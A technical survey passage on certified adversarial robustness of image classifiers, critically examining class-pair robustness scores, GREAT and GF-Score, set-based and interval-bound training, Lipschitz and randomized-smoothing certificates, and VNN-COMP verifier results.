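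A positive score against one class rules out a change to that class, whatever the scores against the others. Suppose a sample classified as fibro-adenoma has a positive score against carcinoma and a negative one against mastopathy. Some permitted change may alter the prediction, but none can turn it into carcinoma, because carcinoma's logit always stays below fibro-adenoma's. The reported result for carcinoma concerns missed cancers. The table lists false alarms, in which another class changes to carcinoma, separately.

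The evidence is thin, however, because the test used only 30 samples, five from each of six classes. If the classifier were fragile on 45% of carcinoma samples, five random ones would still all pass about 5% of the time. The box's proportions also come from the main directions of variation in the dataset, not from the measuring instrument's error, so a doctor can't tell from robustness on this box whether a slightly inaccurate measurement could hide a tumour.

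Zhang and Evans formalise such judgements with a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to every change from one class into another. In the simplest version, each cost is 0 or 1, and an input counts as robust if the lower bound is at least 0 against every rival class with a cost of 1. For a malware detector, the matrix might assign a cost only to the change from malicious to harmless.

Costs can also vary in size. Zhang and Evans consider a forger who raises digits on a cheque, where the cost of each change equals the square of the increase. Changing a 1 into a 2 costs 1, and changing it into a 7 costs 36. For each digit, they add up the costs of all the changes they cannot rule out. If these are the only two for a 1, its total cost is 37. This overstates the possible damage, because the forger can turn the digit into only one other digit at a time. The highest single cost, 36, would be a better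 measure.

Zhang and Evans also include the matrix in the training objective, so that training penalises only the changes to which the matrix assigns a cost. Training against the single change from four to nine reduced the uncertified share from 10.08% to 1.02%, and the ordinary error rate fell slightly to 3.00%. When they assigned a cost to all 45 changes that start from an odd digit, the uncertified share fell less, from 14.45% to 9.97%. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same kind of matrix to classifiers smoothed with random noise.

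### A fragile class or a loose bound?

Zhang and Evans use only lower bounds, so a high uncertified share may reflect a fragile classifier or a loose bound. For a network without robust training, every entry in their MNIST table was 100%. That table doesn't show which pairs are weakest or whether an attack would succeed on any of them.

The remedy is to compute an upper bound for the same inputs and the same rival, using RsU or an attack aimed at that rival. Here are two invented class pairs with 100 inputs each:

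| Pair | Certified (L > 0) | Rival overtakes (U < 0) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 37 |

The lower and upper bounds together show that pair A is fragile. Pair B has similar lower bounds, but its upper bounds don't show whether most of its uncertified inputs are vulnerable. The analyst needs a tighter lower bound or a stronger attack before calling pair B fragile.

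Both bounds must be for the same competing class. An attack that makes the network classify a pullover as a shirt doesn't prove anything about pullovers and coats unless the coat's logit also exceeds the pullover's. If the seriousness of an error depends on which class the network predicts, the analyst also has to check which class has the highest logit at the counterexample.

The bound can be looser for some rivals than for others, even on a single input. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single zonotope as the over-approximation. Each unstable neuron adds a generator of size μ/2, which lowers the score against b by (μ/2)|w_a − w_b|, where w_a and w_b are the neuron's weights in the logits of the predicted class a and the rival b. The score can therefore drop much more against rivals whose weights differ greatly from the predicted class's than against rivals with similar weights.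 This can make distant rivals look closer than they are and obscure the differences the table is meant to show.

### Did the network learn shape?

Kopetzki and Günnemann also use the table to infer what a network has learned. Their smallest Fashion-MNIST classifier was 92% accurate. On cubes, pullovers were less robust against tops and coats, but robust against trousers, dresses, sandals, bags and boots. They conclude that the network had extracted the items' shape and learned that it matters for classification. Neither list includes sneakers or, more importantly, shirts, which also resemble pullovers in shape.

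The pattern fits their explanation, but a much simpler classifier would produce it too. Suppose a classifier has no hidden layers and picks the class whose average image m is closest to the input x, using the logits m·x − ½m·m. For an input equal to the average pullover, the score against class b on a cube is

s_b = ½ Σ_i d_i² − ε Σ_i |d_i|,

where d_i is the difference between the two class averages in feature i. If every difference doubles, the first term quadruples but the second only doubles. Classes with similar averages therefore tend to break first. Pullovers and coats cover many of the same pixels, so this classifier would also be more fragile between them than between pullovers and trousers. It compares the input with stored averages and has no separate representation of shape.

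A better test would vary shape and pixel overlap separately. For example, moving a pullover a few pixels sideways preserves its shape but changes many pixel values. If the scores against coats and trousers stayed roughly the same, the case for shape would be stronger. A larger test set would also help, since the 100 balanced test images include only ten pullovers.

### Class differences in larger models

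Exact class-pair scores are out of reach for most large networks, so researchers have compared their classes with cheaper measures. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, run a classifier once on each of many images from a generative model. If p is the classifier's confidence in the correct class and q its highest confidence in any other class, the image's score is

√(π/2) × max(0, p − q).

The factor √(π/2) is about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average over all the images, and *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) averages the same quantity within each class.

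The formula behind both averages uses the confidences at one point, with no perturbation set and no minimum, so neither average is a reachable-set margin. It also compares the correct class only with its strongest rival, so it yields one number per class instead of one per pair. A low value for cats doesn't show whether dogs or frogs are the main rival.

Li and colleagues present the GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on the average size, in Euclidean distance, of the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. Their proof concerns the average, but Shah and colleagues treat each image's score as a certified bound for that image.

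Even the claim about the average is doubtful. Multiplying all the logits by 10 moves the confidences towards 0 and 1 but doesn't alter the smallest perturbations that change the predicted class. Shah and colleagues make this change when they set a "temperature" of 0.1 for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They choose the temperature at which the models' ranking best matches their ordinary accuracy. One model's average score rises from 0.280 to 0.575. With a large enough factor, nearly every correctly classified image would score about 1.25, no matter how close the nearest adversarial example was. The results are therefore safer to read as average confidence gaps than as guaranteed distances.

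Confidence gaps can still show which group a classifier handles less accurately under attack. Li and colleagues tested DeepFace on classifying generated faces by gender. The average score was 0.763 for faces with glasses and 0.969 for faces without. Under an attack, DeepFace correctly classified 65.8% of the faces with glasses and 89.0% of those without.

Shah and colleagues computed per-class scores for 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 models. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four, while cars had the highest in ten. They attribute this consistency to the data, since cats and dogs look alike, rather than to any particular training method.

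They also report a tension between robustness and fairness, because models with higher aggregate scores tend to have wider gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. The table gives the figures behind this finding for four of the models. Its last column is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality relative to the average, which is 0 if all the classes have the same score.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Aggregate score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap | Gini |
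|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.2% | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.652 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 78.8% | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |

When a model's scores are all low, the gap between its strongest and weakest classes must be small, even if the ratio between them is large. In Wu2020, the strongest class scores only 0.158, so the gap can't exceed that, but the score is 3.4 times that of the weakest class. In Augustin_WRN_ext, the gap is nearly three times as wide, but the strongest class has only twice the score of the weakest. A model with higher scores also isn't necessarily more robust. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have almost equal accuracy under attack, although their aggregate scores differ by a factor of more than four.

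The same reversal appears across all 17 models. The nine with the highest accuracy under attack have an average gap of 0.34 and an average Gini coefficient of 0.17, while the other eight average a smaller gap (0.22) but a higher Gini coefficient (0.23). The more robust models are therefore less equal in absolute terms but more equal in relative terms. Their weakest class also usually has a higher score, so "tension" is a misleading word for this result.

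On ImageNet, Shah and colleagues found two models whose weakest class scored 0.000, which they describe as zero certified robustness. But the formula gives an image a score of zero only if the correct class has no lead even without perturbation. These models almost certainly misclassified nearly every image in those classes, which is a failure of ordinary accuracy.

Certificates provide firmer evidence of class differences. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers were both correct and certified robust within a given Euclidean distance. At a distance of 0.25, one classifier was correct and certified on 58.6% of all test images but on only 26% of those in its worst class.

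Chance alone can't explain this difference, even though the test had only 50 images per class. If every class had a true rate of 58.6%, the lowest of the ten measured rates would typically be about 48%, not 26%. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier with a penalty designed to help the worst class, after which the overall rate was 59.4% and the worst class's rate was 30%. The worst class improved by only two images, from 13 to 15, so that gain is much less certain than the difference between classes.

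### Catching wrong predictions

A low score can also indicate that a single prediction may be wrong. Kopetzki and Günnemann observed that wrong predictions mostly had negative or near-zero scores. They therefore accepted a prediction as reliable only if its scores were above a positive threshold, which they chose using a separate validation set. They tested this rule on Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.005 and compared it with a threshold on the softmax probabilities.

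| | Robustness score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Wrong predictions caught | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 89.5% | 90.7% |

Kopetzki and Günnemann call the robustness score's detection rate significantly higher than softmax's, but they give no counts. The smallest number of wrong predictions that fits both rates is 28. In that case, the robustness score would have caught 21 and softmax 20, a difference of one image.

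The overall rates also imply that about 6% of the predictions were wrong, although the paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 96%. At that error rate, 28 errors would mean a test of about 440 images. The robustness score would then have rejected about six more correct predictions than softmax did, and about a third of the predictions it rejected would have been wrong.

Each method had only one threshold, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A slightly stricter softmax threshold would reject more predictions and might catch the extra error too. A fair test would compare detection rates at thresholds where both methods accept the same share of correct predictions. The overall rate is also a poor guide, because accepting every prediction would have been correct about 94% of the time without catching any errors.

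The methods' similar performance isn't surprising. As ε shrinks, the robustness score approaches the ordinary margin, and the softmax probabilities depend only on those margins. At ε = 0.005, the two methods may be using almost the same information. A larger ε would make the methods differ more, but it would also lower the scores of correct predictions, and a loose bound would lower some scores more than others.

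Even with the better detection rate, a quarter of the wrong predictions passed the threshold. A wrong prediction can score high when the input lies far from any boundary between classes. For example, a shirt may resemble the training pullovers in every feature that the network uses, so the network classifies it as a pullover even after small changes to the input. Wrong labels in the test set can also produce errors with high scores. If someone labelled a pullover as a shirt, the prediction "pullover" counts as an error, but its high score is justified.

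## Training a classifier with the score

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on its training data. Each step requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The zonotope formula makes the robustness score differentiable with respect to the weights too, so Kopetzki and Günnemann add the score to the loss to train more robust networks.

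### How the score depends on the weights

Take a single output zonotope. Let h and k₁, k₂, … be the centre and generators just before the last layer, and w_a and w_b the last layer's weights for the two logits. Leaving out the constants, the score is

s_b = (w_a − w_b)·h − Σ_i |(w_a − w_b)·k_i|.

The score's derivative with respect to w_a is h minus the sum of the k_i, each multiplied by the sign of its own term. This vector is the point of the hidden zonotope where the margin is smallest. For the last layer, a training step on the score is therefore a step on the ordinary margin at the worst point of the computed set. Software propagates the derivatives back through the earlier layers. If the computed set is an over-approximation, training may act on the margin at a point the network cannot produce.

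The derivative is undefined in a few places, such as where an absolute value is zero, but this rarely matters. RsO's caps on the number of pieces cause more trouble. A tiny change in the weights can push the number over a cap, and the score can then drop abruptly in a way the derivative doesn't reflect.

### A penalty that stops at zero

Kopetzki and Günnemann use the loss

L = L_pred + [prediction correct] · max_b ReLU(−s_b).

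The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. The bracket is 1 for correctly classified inputs and 0 for the rest. The second term is how far the overall score falls below zero. An overall score of −0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, while scores of 0 and 3 add nothing. The penalty pushes a negative score up only as far as zero. After that, only the cross-entropy increases the margin, and only at the original input. Zügner and Günnemann had earlier trained graph networks toward positive margins, which leave some room for error.

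The penalty has two weaknesses. First, the score depends on the scale of the logits, so dividing them all by 10 reduces a penalty of 0.5 to 0.05 without changing any prediction, although the cross-entropy counteracts this on correctly classified inputs. Second, the bracket abruptly raises the loss by 2 when the network starts to correctly classify an input with a score of −2.

Kopetzki and Günnemann don't say whether they computed the training scores with RsO or RsU, so it's unclear whether a zero penalty is a certificate.

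They tested the loss on Fashion-MNIST, reduced to 30 features as before, using boxes with ε = 0.1. They trained one network with the loss from the start ("robust training") and another normally first, then with the loss ("retraining"). They compared these networks with one trained normally and one trained with mixup, which uses weighted averages of pairs of images and computes no reachable sets. Accuracy was 91% with normal training, 94% with mixup, 93% with retraining and 92% with robust training.

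Mixup, training with the score-based loss from the start, and retraining with that loss all increased robustness over normal training on cubes, boxes and free sets. Training with the loss from the start did about as well as mixup on boxes and free sets, and retraining did better than mixup on all three shapes. Retraining is therefore the main evidence for the score-based loss, though the extra round of training may explain part of its lead. These small networks also became more accurate as they became more robust, whereas certified training usually reduces accuracy on larger networks.

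### Worst-case logits in the cross-entropy

Interval-bound training, the method of Gowal and colleagues, has no separate penalty. It puts worst-case margins directly into the cross-entropy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the ordinary cross-entropy as

log(1 + Σ_b e^(−m_b)),

where m_b is the true class's margin over class b at the original input. Interval-bound training replaces each m_b with L_b, the lower bound that layer-by-layer intervals give for that margin on a cube around the input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) likewise describes interval propagation as a source of sound lower bounds on logit differences, which makes each L_b a lower bound on the true-class version of the score.

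The resulting loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy over the perturbation set. In the three-class example, the ordinary margins of 1.5 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.27, and the lower bounds of 0.6 and 1.6 give a loss of 0.56. Kopetzki and Günnemann's penalty would be zero here because both bounds are positive, but the interval-bound loss continues to fall as they increase. Every rival class and every misclassified input also contributes to the interval-bound loss.

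Intervals are usually very wide at the start of training, so developers often begin with small perturbations. *BernBRS* (2026) applies interval-bound training to networks that use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU, starting at a tenth of the target ε. After each pass through the training data, it multiplies ε by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of images the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. *BernBRS* measures it on test images when adjusting ε, so later results on the same images may be somewhat too high.

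Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with intervals, although tighter bounds might be expected to help. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

### Shrinking the output zonotope

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, penalise the size of the whole output set. They propagate a zonotope through the network, enclosing each unstable ReLU much as DeepZ does, and obtain an output zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G. Their loss is

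(1 − τ) · (cross-entropy at c) + (τ/ε) · (size of the zonotope),

where the size is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of G, divided by the number of classes. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

The derivatives with respect to c and G form another zonotope, which Koller and colleagues call a gradient set. It assigns each output c + Gβ a gradient with two parts. The first comes from the cross-entropy, is the same for all outputs, and moves the whole set towards a correct prediction. The second is proportional to Gβ, the output's displacement from the centre, so a training step pulls the outputs farthest from the centre inwards the most.

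Koller and colleagues present this as new because earlier methods use the gradient of a single worst-case output, but any loss computed from a zonotope, including the score-based loss, has derivatives with respect to the zonotope's generators. The size term is the more important difference, though it also had a precursor. For regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes, Kopetzki and Günnemann penalised output ranges wider than the input range. Test error rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on one dataset and from 0.12 to 0.18 on another, which they did not consider a significant drop in performance.

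Size is only a rough substitute for the score. A generator (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) shifts all three logits equally, so it lowers no score, while (0.5, −0.5, 0) lowers the score of class 1 against class 2 by 1. The squared entries sum to 0.75 for the first generator and 0.5 for the second, so the size term penalises the harmless one more.

Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They compared their method with interval bounds, with TRADES, which trains on adversarial examples, and with SABR, which computes intervals only on a small box around an adversarial example. Each table cell gives the ordinary accuracy, the accuracy under a PGD attack, and the share of images verified with a single zonotope and no splitting, as percentages.

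| Dataset (ε) | TRADES | Interval bounds | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | 99.4 / 98.4 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | 83.0 / 67.4 / 0.0 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |
| SVHN (0.01) | 91.3 / 78.3 / 0.0 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet (1/255) | 28.1 / 19.8 / 0.0 | 9.6 / 8.8 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 14.8 / 0.02 |

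(Koller and colleagues define the middle figure as the share of images on which the attack succeeds, but it must be the share that survives. Otherwise most MNIST images would be both attacked successfully and proved robust.)

Set-based training gave higher accuracy than both interval methods on every dataset, with and without attacks. MNIST was the only dataset on which it verified the most images, and its lead there over interval bounds was smaller than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, it verified almost no images. It was also the slowest method, taking 61 seconds per pass through MNIST, compared with 20 for interval bounds and 6 for normal training.

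Further tests on a smaller network show how much the size term contributes. Setting τ = 0 removes this term, but a single zonotope still verified 89.4% of MNIST images, compared with 94.0% at τ = 0.1. Koller and colleagues centre each training set on the average of several adversarial examples, so the network learns from attacked inputs even without the size term. On CIFAR-10, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 32.0% to 41.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 61.4% to 54.9%. Both were lower at τ = 0.3 than at 0.1.

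### The price of certified accuracy

The leading methods now combine training on attacks with a small weight on interval bounds. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. They then train a "student" of the same design, using a weighted sum of two terms. One compares the student's probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the original image. The other is the interval-bound loss, whose weight α they vary between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a test on TinyImageNet.

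A larger margin always lowers ordinary cross-entropy, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives two classes 80% and 10%, the student's best margin between them is log 8, or about 2.1.

The table compares the teachers with their students. Attack accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks. Certified accuracy comes from α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

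| Dataset (ε) | Ordinary accuracy, teacher → student | Attack accuracy, teacher → student | Certified accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | 99.5% → 99.3% | 99.0% → 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST (0.3) | 99.4% → 98.9% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | 88.7% → 79.2% | 72.4% → 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 73.6% → 53.7% | 42.0% → 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (1/255) | 46.8% → 40.1% | 33.2% → 31.1% | 28.2% |

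Training for certification barely lowers ordinary accuracy on MNIST but lowers it by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the larger ε. The combined method still clearly improves on interval bounds alone, which reach 67.5% ordinary and 56.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in all five settings. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, their lead over the next-best method, CC-DIST, is at most half a percentage point. When they retrained CC-DIST in their own setup, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was 59.8% instead of the published 64.6%. Differences in setup can apparently change accuracy by far more than the lead, so the order of the top methods is uncertain. SortNet, a specialised network without ReLU, has the highest certified accuracy in their comparison for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (40.4%).

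### More robust or easier to verify?

Training against a bound can raise the computed score without making the classifier more robust. The two-input network from earlier shows how. Give x₂ a weight w, so that

h₁ = x₁ + w·x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − w·x₂,

with y_a = 2.5 and y_b = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) as before. On the cube with ε = 1, the true score is 0.5 for every w between 0 and 1. A single zonotope gives 0.5 − w and intervals give 0.5 − 2w. Reducing w from 1 to 0 therefore raises the interval score from −1.5 to 0.5 while the true score stays the same. A penalty that stops at zero would reduce w only to 0.25.

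This can reduce accuracy on other inputs. With w = 1, the input (0, 5) gives y_b = 5, so the network predicts class b. With w = 0.25, y_b is only 1.25 and the prediction changes to a. If b was correct, tightening the intervals has made the network misclassify this input.

The input (1, 0) has a margin of 0.5 for every w, so the upper bound U found by an attack stays at 0.5 while the lower bound L rises to meet it. If training raises L but not U, the lower bound may only have become tighter. A higher U suggests greater robustness, unless the attack has just become less effective. The clearest evidence of a real gain is an L after training that exceeds the U from before training, after adjusting for any change in the scale of the logits.

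The CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 show the same difference on a larger scale. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero and the student's at 35.8%, yet attacks succeed less often against the teacher. Ranking the two by lower bounds alone would make the student look far more robust. The attack results suggest that the teacher is more robust, but they don't prove it, because AutoAttack may have missed counterexamples for the teacher. The figure of zero is also uncertain because it comes from only the first 10 images. α,β-CROWN verified none of them within 1,000 seconds, which would happen about 5% of the time even if it could verify 26% of all images.

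The TinyImageNet test supports the same conclusion. As α decreases, ordinary and attack accuracy both rise. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but then falls sharply while attack accuracy continues to improve.

A cleaner comparison would keep the architecture fixed and vary only the training. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that allows this. The developers of CORA, the toolbox that Koller and colleagues use, trained the same architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They used normal, interval-bound and set-based training for each dataset, which gives nine networks.

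The competition adds up each tool's points over the whole benchmark, but an analyst could instead compare results for the same image across the three training methods. If the verifier finds a counterexample for the normally trained network and a proof for the set-based one, set-based training has made the classifier more robust on that image. If the verifier runs out of time on the normally trained network but finds a proof for the set-based one, the set-based network is easier to verify, but the normally trained one may be just as robust.

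## How the score compares with certificates and other robustness measures

A positive overall score on a sound over-approximation, however small, certifies that the input is robust, while a negative score does not show whether the input is robust. Maleki and colleagues use the term "false negatives" for robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify. Nobody can count these directly, but the share of robust inputs in a test set must lie between the share that a verifier certifies and the share on which attacks fail.

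The size of the score is a distance between logits, while most other robustness measures give a distance between inputs. The two kinds of measure can rank the same inputs differently.

### Equal scores, different radii

Consider a network with a single input x, three hidden neurons and the logits

y_a = 5·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5),  y_b = ReLU(−x).

The margin is 5x for x between 0 and 0.5, and 3 − x above that, so the network predicts class a between 0 and 3. If the inputs 0.2 and 2.4 can each change by up to ε = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.5 for both, at x = 0.1 for the first and x = 2.5 for the second. Their scores are equal, but the first input keeps its class only up to a change of 0.2, and the second up to a change of 0.6.

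The ranking of the two inputs depends on ε. The first input's score falls from 1 without perturbation to 0 at ε = 0.2, while the second's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The radius doesn't depend on a choice of ε, but it doesn't measure the size of the margin. A classifier whose margin is 0.01 everywhere has an unlimited radius, yet a small numerical error in the logits could change all its predictions.

### From a score to a radius

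A bound on how fast the margin can change connects the two measures. A function has *Lipschitz constant* K if its values at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. For cubes, this distance is the largest difference in any single feature.

Suppose the overall score on the cube of size e is s, and every margin has Lipschitz constant K. Take any input in the larger cube of size e + t. Moving each feature back by at most t gives an input in the original cube, where every margin is at least s. The margins at the outer input are therefore at least s − Kt, which is positive if t is below s/K. The certificate extends to every size below

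e + s/K.

In the one-input example, K = 5 holds everywhere and gives a radius of 0.1 + 0.5/5 = 0.2 for both inputs. This radius is exact for the first input but far too low for the second. The margin has a slope of only −1 around the second input, so the local constant K = 1 gives the exact radius of 0.6. A local constant is valid only if it holds throughout the region the argument covers.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both s and K by 10, so s/K stays the same. Dividing by K converts the score from an arbitrary unit into a distance between inputs.

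With e = 0, the score is the margin, and the formula becomes the usual Lipschitz certificate, margin divided by K. Starting from a larger set can give a much better result when K is loose. In the two-input network used for the propagation methods, the true constant is 2, but a quick bound that multiplies the largest amplification of each layer gives 2 × 2 = 4. With K = 4, the margin of 2.5 at the original input certifies sizes below 2.5/4 = 0.625, while the score of 0.5 at ε = 1 certifies sizes below 1 + 0.5/4 = 1.125. The exact radius is 1.25.

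The improvement requires a good score. Layer-by-layer intervals give −1.5 at ε = 1, which extends nothing.

A high score guarantees a minimum distance to the nearest class change, but an input far from any class change can still have a low score if its margin is small and changes little around it.

### Searching for the radius

An analyst can also find a certified radius without K by running a verifier at several values of ε. If the certificate holds at ε = 0 and fails at ε = 0.1, halving this range ten times locates the change to within about 0.0001. Each halving requires solving a separate verification problem. Problems near the exact radius tend to be the slowest because the worst-case margin there is close to zero, so only a very tight bound can determine its sign.

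Checking even a single perturbation size can take a long time. For a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained for certification, with 10,000 test images each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without a decision. Those runs alone add up to almost 35 days of computing.

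Undecided inputs can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wider one 60.3%. But 6.6% of images were undecided for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. Their true robust accuracies could be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust.

A search over many inputs yields a *robustness distribution*, which shows how the certified radii vary across a test set. The distribution contains more information than a single certified accuracy because it gives the certified accuracy at every ε. This accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. A table of scores at one ε doesn't show how the radii vary, but it does show which rival class comes closest.

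A quantile can summarise the distribution. For example, an analyst can report that 95% of inputs have a certified radius of at least 0.02. A search that runs out of time still gives a lower bound on the radius, which is often enough to place the input above the quantile, whereas an exact average needs the exact radius of every input.

If an analyst draws 59 inputs at random and certifies a radius for each, then with 95% confidence the smallest radius holds for at least 95% of future inputs from the same source (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). Someone who needs a guarantee for a specific input still has to verify that input.

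### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the Lipschitz constant instead of bounding it. It computes the margin's gradient at batches of random points around the input and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the steepest slope in the region from these maxima, and divides the margin at the input by that estimate.

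This works well for the one-input network above, where nearly every random point has the relevant slope. It can fail badly if the steep part is small. Suppose a margin is 1 everywhere except between x = 0.3 and x = 0.301, where it drops to −1 and rises again. ReLU neurons can represent this shape exactly. For the input 0, the true score is −1 on every perturbation set that includes this interval.

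If we draw 1,000 random points within a distance of 1 from the input, each has a 0.05% chance of landing in the notch, so all of them miss it about 61% of the time. When they all miss, every sampled gradient is zero and the estimate is as large as the search region allows, even though the prediction changes just beyond a distance of 0.3. Extrapolating from the sampled gradients can't correct this, because zeros give no information about the notch.

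### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* avoids the problem of finding K by replacing the classifier with one whose smoothness is known. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and predicts the class that the original network would then choose most often. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the standard bound for normally distributed noise. If σ is the noise's standard deviation and p the probability of the predicted class, then after a perturbation of Euclidean length r this probability is still at least

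Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class remains the most likely one as long as this exceeds one half, which means for every r below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a probability of 84.1% gives a radius of 0.5.

Randomized smoothing also uses a Lipschitz constant to convert a score into a radius. Here Φ⁻¹(p) serves as the score, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ for any network. The method therefore requires no access to the weights, and it scales to models far too large for zonotope analysis.

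The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who deploys the original network has no guarantee. In the notch example, noise with σ = 0.5 lands in the notch less than 0.1% of the time, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of more than 1.5, but the original network still changes its prediction in the notch.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Zargarbashi and colleagues run the network 2,000 times per image, using 50 runs to choose the class and 1,950 to bound p. The guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and the number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 1,950 samples agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only about 99.6%, which caps the radius at about 1.35 for σ = 0.5.

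On ImageNet, their smoothed ResNet-50 was correct and certified for 56.1% of images at a radius of 0.14. The best network they list that obtains a certificate from a single run is LipNeXt-2B, whose design limits its Lipschitz constant. It reaches 41.2% at the same radius. The architectures differ, so the gap doesn't measure the value of smoothing alone.

These Euclidean radii are not comparable with the ε of a cube. An ImageNet input of the usual size has 150,528 features, so the largest cube that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.14 has ε = 0.14/√150,528, or about 0.0004. This is less than a tenth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

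| Measure | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a sound over-approximation | every input in the perturbation set | one propagation, or exponentially many pieces with splitting |
| Radius by search | every input within the radius | several verification problems |
| Lipschitz bound | every input within the radius | one run once K is known |
| Quantile of radii | a share of future inputs, with stated confidence | one search per sampled input |
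| CLEVER | nothing (an estimate) | many gradients |
| Randomized smoothing | every input within the radius, for the smoothed classifier, with high confidence | about 2,000 runs |

### Verifiers that stop at the sign

A complete verifier can stop once it has proved that the score is positive, without computing its value. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deducts 150 for an incorrect result, and gives no credit for the size of the margin.

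An analyst can still extract the score from such a verifier. Adding t to the constant in class b's logit lowers every margin against b by t, so the modified network passes against b only if the original score is above t. If the score is known to be between −4 and 4, ten runs of the verifier with different values of t narrow it to within 0.008. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new specification format for the 2026 competition, can also express such a condition on the outputs directly, which version 1.0 could not.

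The table gives the number of main-track instances that selected verifiers solved. An instance is one property of one network. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 track had 3,373 instances and used different benchmarks from the 2025 track.

| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 |
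| NNV | 1,101 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | – | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 1,378 |

CORA computes reachable sets with zonotopes and NNV with star sets, and both solved far fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds. The use of sets does not explain the whole difference. PyRAT also relies on zonotopes and came third in both years, and Vibecheck, which combines zonotopes and star sets with linear bounds, nearly matched the winner. NNV runs most of its methods on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN uses a GPU. CORA's 2026 results cover only 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so it did not attempt or could not process many of the instances it left unsolved.

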